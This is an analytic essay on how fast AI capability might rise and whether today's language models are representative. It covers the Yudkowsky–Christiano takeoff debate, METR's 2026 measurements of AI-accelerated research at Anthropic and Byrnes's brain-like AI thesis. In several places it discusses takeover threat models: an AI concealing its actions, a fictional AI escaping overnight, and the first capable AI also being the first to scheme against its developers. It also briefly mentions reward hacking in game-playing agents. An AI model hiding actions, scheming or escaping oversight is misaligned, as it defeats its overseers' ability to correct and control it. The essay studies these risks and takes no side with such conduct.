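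Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could greatly improve their ability to make it. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would not overlook such an easy gain for long. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales would jump when it opened one, but few companies would wait so long. Christiano's reply persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimpanzee analogy.

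At about the same time, in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, AI Impacts introduced a collection of reasons to expect a jump and expressed disappointment that the debate had changed so few minds. It also said that AI might take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, although this seemed less likely. So even in 2018, some people studying jumps thought a catastrophe was possible without one.

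### Yudkowsky's answer

The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began with Yudkowsky's running comments on the 2018 essay, and the two then talked directly. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker AI would come before the strongest one, but thought this proved very little, because the weaker AI might exist for only two hours and have little effect. He gave the example of a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction, which existed only an hour before the first one that could. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would not do 95% as much damage as one that could hide everything, because it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide the rest.

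He also expected regulation to keep useful AI from showing up in economic statistics. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay, so a better AI would save hardly any time. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky seriously suggests that AI could end the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. The slow diffusion that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore one reason Yudkowsky expects so little warning.

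They also disagreed about recursive self-improvement. Christiano argued that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops do not work so smoothly, and again used nuclear physics as his example. Suppose a pile contains a thousand free neutrons. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, practically none will be left after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, there will be about 22 million.

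Alexander doubts the comparison fits, because an AI would keep each discovery it made, whereas neutrons disappear. Even one improvement a year would accumulate, so there may be no sharp threshold to cross. He also supposes Christiano would say the loop began when programmers started using AI coding tools, with AI taking over a growing share of research from there. Yudkowsky would then need a reason to expect a long period in which better AI hardly helps, followed by a sudden explosion.

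Yudkowsky's other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that even if some measure of AI rises smoothly, nobody knows which value marks the point of danger. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary intelligence score that triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Because the rate of progress is the same in both years, only people who already knew what each score meant would have seen the upheaval coming.

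The two struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because Yudkowsky also expects fairly steady growth until the end. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving slightly higher odds to an early win. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but this is at most weak evidence for his view, because progress in mathematics can be fast without a sudden jump.

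Both men's views were less extreme than the debate might suggest. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 1/3 chance. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave his version of a slow takeoff 69%, nearly the same as his own figure, though their estimate fell by about four points after the debate. In a small survey of readers, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky).

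### A book that claims not to need a fast takeoff

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence will kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. They want a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Collier objects that the argument depends on a fast takeoff, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and never defends.

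Collier objects to the authors' claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", which restates Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try. She thinks this claim assumes that studying today's AIs can teach nothing about the dangerous one. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one shot. Yudkowsky had responded to an earlier version of the review by denying that his arguments depended on fast takeoff, but she was not convinced.

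Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Harms pointed out that the book's fictional AI cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost power. The authors wrote it that way to show that their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In Harms's view, they consider current safety research relevant but insufficient for a very hard problem.

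Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover shortly before it would hit Earth. Engineers know a great deal about spacecraft, but they have only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because nobody would survive a failure.

In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that she had been wrong to call an intelligence explosion essential to the book, but she still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the dangerous AI and earlier ones. Harms had defined the dangerous AI as one that can take over the world, so by definition people could not survive a failure. But whether an AI can take over depends on what people and other AIs do, as well as on its intelligence. Collier expects a wide range of AIs that are better than human experts but still unable to defeat everyone, partly because designing new biological weapons may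 require many slow experiments. People might survive several failures with AIs in that range.

Collier also explained that her main target was the authors' certainty. She would have accepted the claim that AI has an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and she conceded that their case might be plausible even without a discontinuity. So on her account, gradual progress is a reason to doubt that catastrophe is certain, but the risk could still be unacceptably high.

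Some of the argument was about whether the book's story contains a jump at all. In the story, engineers leave an AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Collier read this as an AI waking up with new abilities and desires. Another participant objected that earlier models in the story have similar thoughts but aren't capable enough to act on them. Both readings seem reasonable, because a small increase in ability can make a plan work that would previously have failed. Yudkowsky made the same point about concealment in 2021.

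Other reviewers wanted to know more about the time between now and superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who strongly recommended the first two parts of the book, expects the world to change in ways that might affect whether everyone dies, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher William MacAskill complained that the book skips the period when people could use roughly human-level AI to help align the next generation.

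MacAskill gave his estimates in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, developers will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. Some others expect ten or more. He thinks this difference may explain much of why he is more optimistic than they are, though he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger intelligence explosion. He puts the existential risk from an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, and favours slowing the explosion down. He also asks how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident that safety work will be insufficient, even with AI's help and extra time. This is a fair question, because we can't infer how likely an attempt is to fail from the fact that we get only one.

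### One parameter

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks takeoff speed now explains most of the disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago, people who dismissed the risk often thought AGI was a century away. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay online by February 2026, Cotra observes that even relatively skeptical people now often expect AGI within ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them stay calm because they expect AGI to transform the real world very slowly.

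Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The parameter is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would then make in each calendar year.

In a fast takeoff, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. In a "slow" takeoff, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines also do the physical work of producing chips and everything else it runs on. People see these physical changes coming, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many skeptics expect no takeoff and think AI will make research modestly faster, or only keep it from slowing down.

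The table gives an invented pace for each of these views and assumes that it stays constant.

| View | Old-style years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth | Time to gain a century of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1 | 6 months | 100 years |
| "Slow" takeoff | 20 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Fast takeoff | 500 | 250 years | about 10 weeks |

If there is no takeoff, people can deal with AI's harms as they arise, and a company six months ahead has only an ordinary commercial advantage. In that case, a general pause in AI development would delay the benefits and prevent little harm.

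In a "slow" takeoff, the danger becomes obvious before it becomes overwhelming. Governments have time to get involved, and researchers can test AIs that are slightly less capable than humans. A ten-year technological lead is serious, but well short of the thirty years that Kokotajlo thought would have been enough for conquest in the industrial era. Alexander expects many companies and governments to shape the outcome, so he thinks people who foresee this kind of takeoff should work mainly on policy.

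A fast takeoff gives the public little warning, and researchers have to prepare their safety methods without trial and error. Whoever is ahead can probably impose their will on everyone else, if they can control their own AI. Cotra thinks slowing down is clearly worthwhile if takeoff is fast, because it might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they face the technology of 2200.

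This parameter mainly measures how takeoff looks from outside the AI companies. Cotra notes that even in the fast case, a graph of AI's intellectual abilities would rise smoothly, so a company's employees might see the danger long before the public did. People also define "AGI" differently. Someone with a less demanding definition will expect AGI sooner, and so expect a longer takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, even if they agree with everyone else about when superintelligence will arrive.

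### Speed and response time

The best evidence for Cotra's claim is that so many optimists' views depend on gradual progress. Shah would side more with his critic if takeoff were sudden, OpenAI's case for learning by release assumes that progress is continuous, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect to have decades to prepare for whatever follows the world they describe. Even one argument for developing AGI soon also relies on gradual progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains that proponents of this argument think takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts early, partly because only a handful of leading laboratories would have to coordinate.

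However, many people expect a gradual takeoff and still see a great deal of risk. Christiano warned in 2018 that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared in advance. He later explained that he was predicting steady growth in AI's performance, not that AI was safe or even that the risk would emerge gradually. Greenblatt, who expected AI to pass through the human range over a few years, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. Raemon finds a smooth takeoff potentially more frightening than a sudden one, because the world may change so much while people carry out a plan that the plan no longer works.

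Others doubt that the exact speed of a fast takeoff matters much. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that fast takeoff was a core premise of the classic case for AI risk. A commenter on his critique of Yudkowsky agreed, as long as "fast" covers anything from a week to ten years, but saw little difference between a week and a year because either would probably end in disaster. The commenter thought five years or more with AI in the human range would make the situation look very different. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, similarly said that two and a half years with AI of human scientific ability, before any AI could destroy the world, would hardly change his estimate of the risk, but that six years might lower it significantly.

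These views make sense if safety work takes a long time. If making AI safe requires five years of work with human-level systems, a one-week takeoff and a one-year takeoff are both too short, and the difference between them hardly matters. If the work takes six months, a year is enough and a week is not, so whether people survive may depend on takeoff speed. People who disagree about whether speed matters may therefore be disagreeing about how long the work will take.

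For the same reason, smooth progress offers little reassurance by itself. Harms notes that AI 2027 extrapolates existing trends to an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. In that scenario, people have several chances to notice the danger but do not stop in time.

Institutions also respond at different speeds, so the same takeoff can be gradual enough for one and too fast for another. If a takeoff lasts two years, a company that can diagnose a fault and retrain its model in two months has time for twelve corrections, while a legislature that needs three years to pass a law doesn't have time to pass one.

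Yudkowsky is especially pessimistic about institutions. In his 2021 comments, he pointed out that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. If he is right, a slower takeoff may give people more time without making them act. But people can also shorten their response time. For example, a government could decide what evidence would justify halting a training run before that evidence appears.

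Many disagreements between people who expect a takeoff and people who do not stem from takeoff speed. Among those who do expect one, speed matters mainly in relation to how long an adequate response takes. If takeoff is slow enough compared with that time, developers get several attempts, but Harms raises the possibility that the first AI able to take over will also be the first to seriously try to scheme. Developers could then have years of practice with weaker systems that had never tried to deceive them. For this reason, some people consider the kind of AI a more fundamental point of dispute than takeoff speed.

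## Evidence on whether AI capability will rise gradually

Most people who expect a fast takeoff think recursive self-improvement will cause it. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, so this process is now partly measurable. The gradual-gain premise depends on whether AI's help makes progress somewhat faster or makes it keep accelerating until people can no longer respond.

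### The feedback loop

AI improves through more computing power (compute) and better software. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work developers get from a given amount of compute. If developers double this efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, which improves the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

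The result depends on the returns to software research, which Davidson and Houlden call *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each round of research adds more than enough AI labour to make up for the greater difficulty of the next round. Progress slows down when *r* is below 1.

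Imagine a field that has done 100 units of research and does another 100 units a year, so it needs 12 months to double its total. For simplicity, assume that its pace changes only at each doubling. If *r* is 2, software efficiency then quadruples, and the field does 400 units a year. It needs 200 more units for the next doubling, which takes six months. The third doubling takes three months, and the fourth takes six weeks. In less than two years, the software is 256 times as efficient.

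If *r* is ½, the first doubling of research raises efficiency by a factor of only about 1.4. The second doubling takes 17 months, the third takes 24 and the fourth takes 34. Together, the four doublings take more than seven years and make the software four times as efficient.

Efficiency is proportional to *C*^*r*, where *C* is the total research done so far. AI does research at a rate proportional to efficiency, so the percentage growth rate of *C* is proportional to *C*^(*r* − 1). This growth rate rises over time only if *r* is greater than 1.

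The accelerating case would look gradual at first. A developer that needs four months to fix a dangerous fault could finish within either of the first two intervals but not the third.

Software progress can't accelerate forever, because there is a limit to how efficient software can get. Davidson and Houlden therefore also model how far software is from that limit, and how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. A large initial speed-up could be dangerous even if *r* were slightly below 1, because a lot of progress might happen before the slowdown became noticeable.

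In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and cause extremely fast progress, even without more chips. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The estimates also describe a period when people did the research, and *r* might be different once AI does it.

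### Whether experiments need more chips

The main counterargument is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might be waiting for results. Training a new model from scratch also takes months.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This holds if researchers can go on learning from experiments of the same size. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a test that used to occupy 1,000 chips for a day will need only 100. But if an idea's value shows up only in the newest and strongest models, researchers will have to run larger tests, and each one will still occupy 1,000 chips for a day.

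*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for research. Under this formula, doubling labour while compute stays fixed speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.46.

If better software adds AI labour but doesn't let researchers run more experiments, the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The field with an *r* of 2 would still accelerate, but its second doubling would take about 11 months instead of six. If the number of experiments researchers could run grew as fast as AI labour, the threshold would return to 1. So even people who agree on *r* can disagree about whether progress will accelerate.

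### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

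Much of the public case for gradual progress rests on a trend line. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

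At the low end of that range, there was hardly any acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

A single jump could also make the line steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be interpreted as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend, because their scores continue the steeper line.

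Other evidence also suggests that AI progress has sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, so acceleration is not always evidence that AI is improving AI.

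### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, separate from its training compute. Counting this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Since *r* assumes a fixed number of chips, the speed-up is weaker evidence that better software can sustain the loop alone if it needed many more chips. This is true even if AI deserves indirect credit because the researchers might have had little use for the extra chips without it.

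*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra research labour the speed-up would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If overall progress doubled and only software progress accelerated, software must have improved about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is a factor of about ten.

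Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Records of code output also suggest a speed-up, but they don't measure research directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output.

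Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It compounds if and only if *r* is above the threshold. Cotra's figures could support a less alarming view, since they imply that roughly ten times as much labour only doubled the pace of progress.

A doubling in the pace of progress does not show which side of the threshold we are on. Suppose the field with an *r* of ½ suddenly gained ten times as much labour. Progress would speed up dramatically, and observers might think after a year that an explosion had begun, but the pace would then decline as discoveries became harder. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether progress keeps accelerating when the growth of compute does not.

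METR may know more about this than it could publish, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is a worrying judgement from people who saw the data, but outsiders cannot check it.

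### When the public finds out

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's work is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Cotra reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Even an announcement that it had met the threshold would not show that the progress had already happened, because the policy also counts progress the company expects.

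Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

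The gradual-gain premise requires people to notice each step before the next. In this case, the public learned about a possible doubling months after it began to appear in the company's private figures. A three-month delay is tolerable when a large step in capability takes a year, but much less so when it takes six weeks.

Measurement may also get worse as models improve. Models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's standard tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

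### Choosing what to try

The loop also needs someone to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's evidence suggests that its models are far better at carrying out research than at choosing its direction. In April 2026, with the goal and measure of success fixed in advance, Claude Mythos Preview made the code for training a small AI model run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

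In another trial, Anthropic had AI agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

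Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so these results do not show that models choose better than people. But the rise suggests that the models' judgement is improving.

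Better judgement would also ease the compute bottleneck, because a laboratory that wastes fewer experiments can learn as much with fewer chips. Still, choosing the next step in an investigation is easier than deciding which problem to work on for a year.

If people must still supply the judgement, this limits how fast research can go. If setting directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and never gets faster, research can speed up at most 20-fold, even if AI does everything else instantly. That would rule out an unlimited explosion but still allow two decades of research in a year. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models already do well. It acknowledges that progress could stall because judgement does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short,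 though it thinks this unlikely.

The evidence from 2026 therefore makes acceleration probable and gives good reason to think AI is causing a large part of it. It does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself. Gains could still be gradual if discoveries get harder quickly enough or if limited compute slows the feedback loop, but there is much less reason to assume they will be than there was a year earlier.

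### Gradual progress by agreement

People could also choose to make progress gradual. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. At the end of November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the shared capability limits that Constantin reported. They wanted the limits to change over time and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

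Pachocki suggested defining such limits in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might push companies to use more reinforcement learning.

Such a shift would also weaken the case for alignment by default, which is strongest for systems that learn mainly from human text.

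A compute limit that covered only the largest training runs might miss a great deal of progress, since faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Tadepalli's analysis supports restricting the compute that companies use for research, which would slow the loop more directly if experiments are the bottleneck.

Any such rule also requires that outsiders be able to see how companies use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. But midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

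An argument that relies on an enforced slowdown is different from one that expects progress to be slow anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI would progress gradually without an agreement and, if it would not, a 40% chance that developers would agree to slow down and keep their promise. The total chance of gradual progress is then 70%. That figure can't be used to argue that an agreement is unnecessary, because 20 of the 70 percentage points come from the agreement.

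The two arguments also need different evidence. Data about *r* and experiments can support the expectation that progress will be naturally slow. An enforced slowdown depends on whether rivals can check one another and whether they will act before a disaster forces them to. It could also end abruptly. If companies kept buying chips during an agreement that then collapsed, they might advance faster than they would have without it. A limit based on predicting text might not apply to a new kind of AI that learned little from text.

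## Whether today's language models tell us about later systems

METR's measurements at Anthropic, like most evidence about AI safety, come from language models. The representativeness premise is that the AI that could cause a catastrophe resembles today's models in the ways that matter for safety. If the premise is false, the measurements are not evidence about that AI. Four features of today's models matter most because optimistic claims depend on them.

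| Feature of today's models | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| They learn first from human text | AI picks up roughly human values before it becomes dangerous |
| They write out their reasoning in words people can read | Developers can notice bad aims and trace failures to their causes |
| Their weights stay fixed after training | Tests on copies of a system remain valid while people use it |
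| They need enormous computing power | Few groups can build the strongest AI, and outsiders can keep track of them |

A later system could keep some of these features and lose others. A model that continued learning after release would no longer have fixed weights, but it might still have first been trained on human text. So it makes little sense to accept or reject the premise as a whole.

### A brain-like algorithm

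Steven Byrnes, who wanted Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay if AI's methods changed, expects the strongest AI to lack at least three of the four features. He thinks more than 95% of AI safety researchers expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. In two essays from 2025 on "foom" and "doom" (a sudden takeoff, and the human extinction that follows it), he complained that many of them readily agree, when asked, that AI's methods might change first, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

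Byrnes thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human brain, whose outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units that he thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the rest of the body. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets without being taught how.

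Byrnes guesses that training an AI with such an algorithm would take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so training the new AI would take about 2 × 10^22. One participant in the discussion of the essays put the 2025 price of 3 × 10^23 operations at roughly $200,000. At that price, training the new AI would cost about $13,000, and Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train one.

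He also expects a sudden takeoff. A language model can be impressive long before it can work things out for itself, because it copies what people already know. The new kind of AI would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do anything useful that language models couldn't, it would have overcome nearly all the obstacles to superintelligence. He puts the remaining research at 30 person-years or less, and the remaining time at anywhere from almost nothing to two years. This takeoff would not need recursive self-improvement, so the evidence about returns to software research has little bearing on it.

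The new method would make alignment harder too. A language model picks up human habits along with human skills, but Byrnes thinks a brain gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement and planning, which select actions for their results. He expects an AI that worked this way to be ruthless unless someone discovered how to give it something like human kindness, which is the subject of his research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on rivals to language models, gives a mild early example. OpenAI researchers trained agents by reinforcement to play a boat-racing game, and the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

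### Losing two premises at once

If takeoff is fast but the AI is still a language model, developers can use safety methods they worked out beforehand. If the AI is of a new kind but takeoff is gradual, they have time to work out new methods. In Byrnes's scenario they can do neither, because a single discovery makes both the gradual-gain premise and the representativeness premise false.

The other optimistic arguments are no stronger in this scenario. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has put the new kind of AI to practical use, so slow diffusion would not protect anyone. AIs of the old kind could not keep the superintelligence in check, because it would be far more capable. Governments that monitored large data centres would miss a project that needed only a few ordinary chips. A group with a long lead could keep its algorithm secret and proceed cautiously, but Byrnes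 thinks this would realistically gain months rather than years.

In 2025 he guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes put the probability of doom at about 90%, though he was reluctant to choose a number. He also withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used to describe the future of language models, because it implied that they would stop improving at everything, and even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match a human brain in some abilities. This claim is more careful but harder to test, because whenever a language model does something impressive, he can say that it was not one of the abilities he meant.

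Byrnes described fairly precisely one ability, that of continually inventing new fields of knowledge and building on them, as people have done since prehistory. He doubts that language models would keep doing this if millions of them were sealed in a data centre for thousands of years, with a simulated world to explore but no new training data.

### Would a new method start weak?

Researchers have tried many alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. A participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that several perform about as well but none is much better, and inferred that progress comes mostly from scale. Another replied that the designs may all share a limitation because they share an approach. This reply seems right, because if the designs all learn by predicting text, their similar results are weak evidence about an AI that learns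 in some other way.

Greenblatt's objection is stronger. He argues that a weaker version of any new method will come before the complete one, and that developers will probably combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. He also expects the first useful version to be inefficient. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone will use a far larger cluster of chips to train a system that automates much of AI research. He estimates that even in Go, a program like AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to reach strongly superhuman play as to reach skilled human play.

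How long a hundredfold increase in computing power takes depends on where the chips come from. If a company has to buy them and can quadruple its supply every year, it will need more than three years. But if it first tries the method on 1% of the chips it already owns, it can make the whole increase at once. Greenblatt acknowledges that data centres built for language models could speed up the transition. His objection therefore makes a takeoff from a laptop unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff at a large company.

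Another participant argued that evolution can only keep changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, and an AI with some of them should already work to some degree. A third answered that engineers may not find the parts in the order evolution did. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place. Byrnes agrees that his AI would work badly before it worked well, but he doubts the bad version would impress anyone, since language models would already be better.

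The rivals that have raised the most money seem to fit Greenblatt's prediction better than Byrnes's. Several companies are building world models, which learn how actions change their surroundings. Oliver Cameron, who heads one of these companies, Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To improve, they will need far more data, including videos of people doing housework, and this data is harder to collect than text. But the discovery Byrnes fears might come from researchers who get little attention.

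Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is aimed at people who are reassured by the need for a new method. Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. His figures fit a version in which the chance of a change within the next *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. The rule is crude, but it shows that the danger could be near even if language models aren't enough.

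Alexander also expects a new method to continue the existing trend. Companies have little reason to risk trying one while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already knew, and progress would probably resume where language models had left off, at about the same rate. This would preserve the gradual-gain premise but not the representativeness premise, because capability could keep rising smoothly while companies replaced an AI that had learned from people with one that hadn't.

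Language models might also become superintelligent before anyone finds a better method. Transformer considers it increasingly likely that they will at least reach general intelligence first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Those ideas might come from language models. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, points out that a model good enough at research could invent a way for AI to keep learning, though he doesn't expect this soon.

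Byrnes thinks language models will help with the discovery only as other software tools do, and that it would hardly matter if they made it themselves. He is right that having a language model design the new AI would not make it safer. But people would have much more warning, since they would already be living with AI that could make major scientific discoveries.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

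Such discoveries have come sooner than almost anyone expected. In 2025 Byrnes responded to the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found a much better kind of AI if it existed. He replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, despite a long-standing $1 million prize. He added that the proof, like the core of intelligence he proposes, might be elegant but hard to find.

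On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. They published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes an independent check of all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, which found no errors. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence.

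Byrnes's illustration partly holds up. The hypothesis went unproved for 167 years despite the fame and money a proof would bring, so valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. It is less clear whether the proof is elegant. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. But Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it enormously, and a shortened computer-checked version followed within days.

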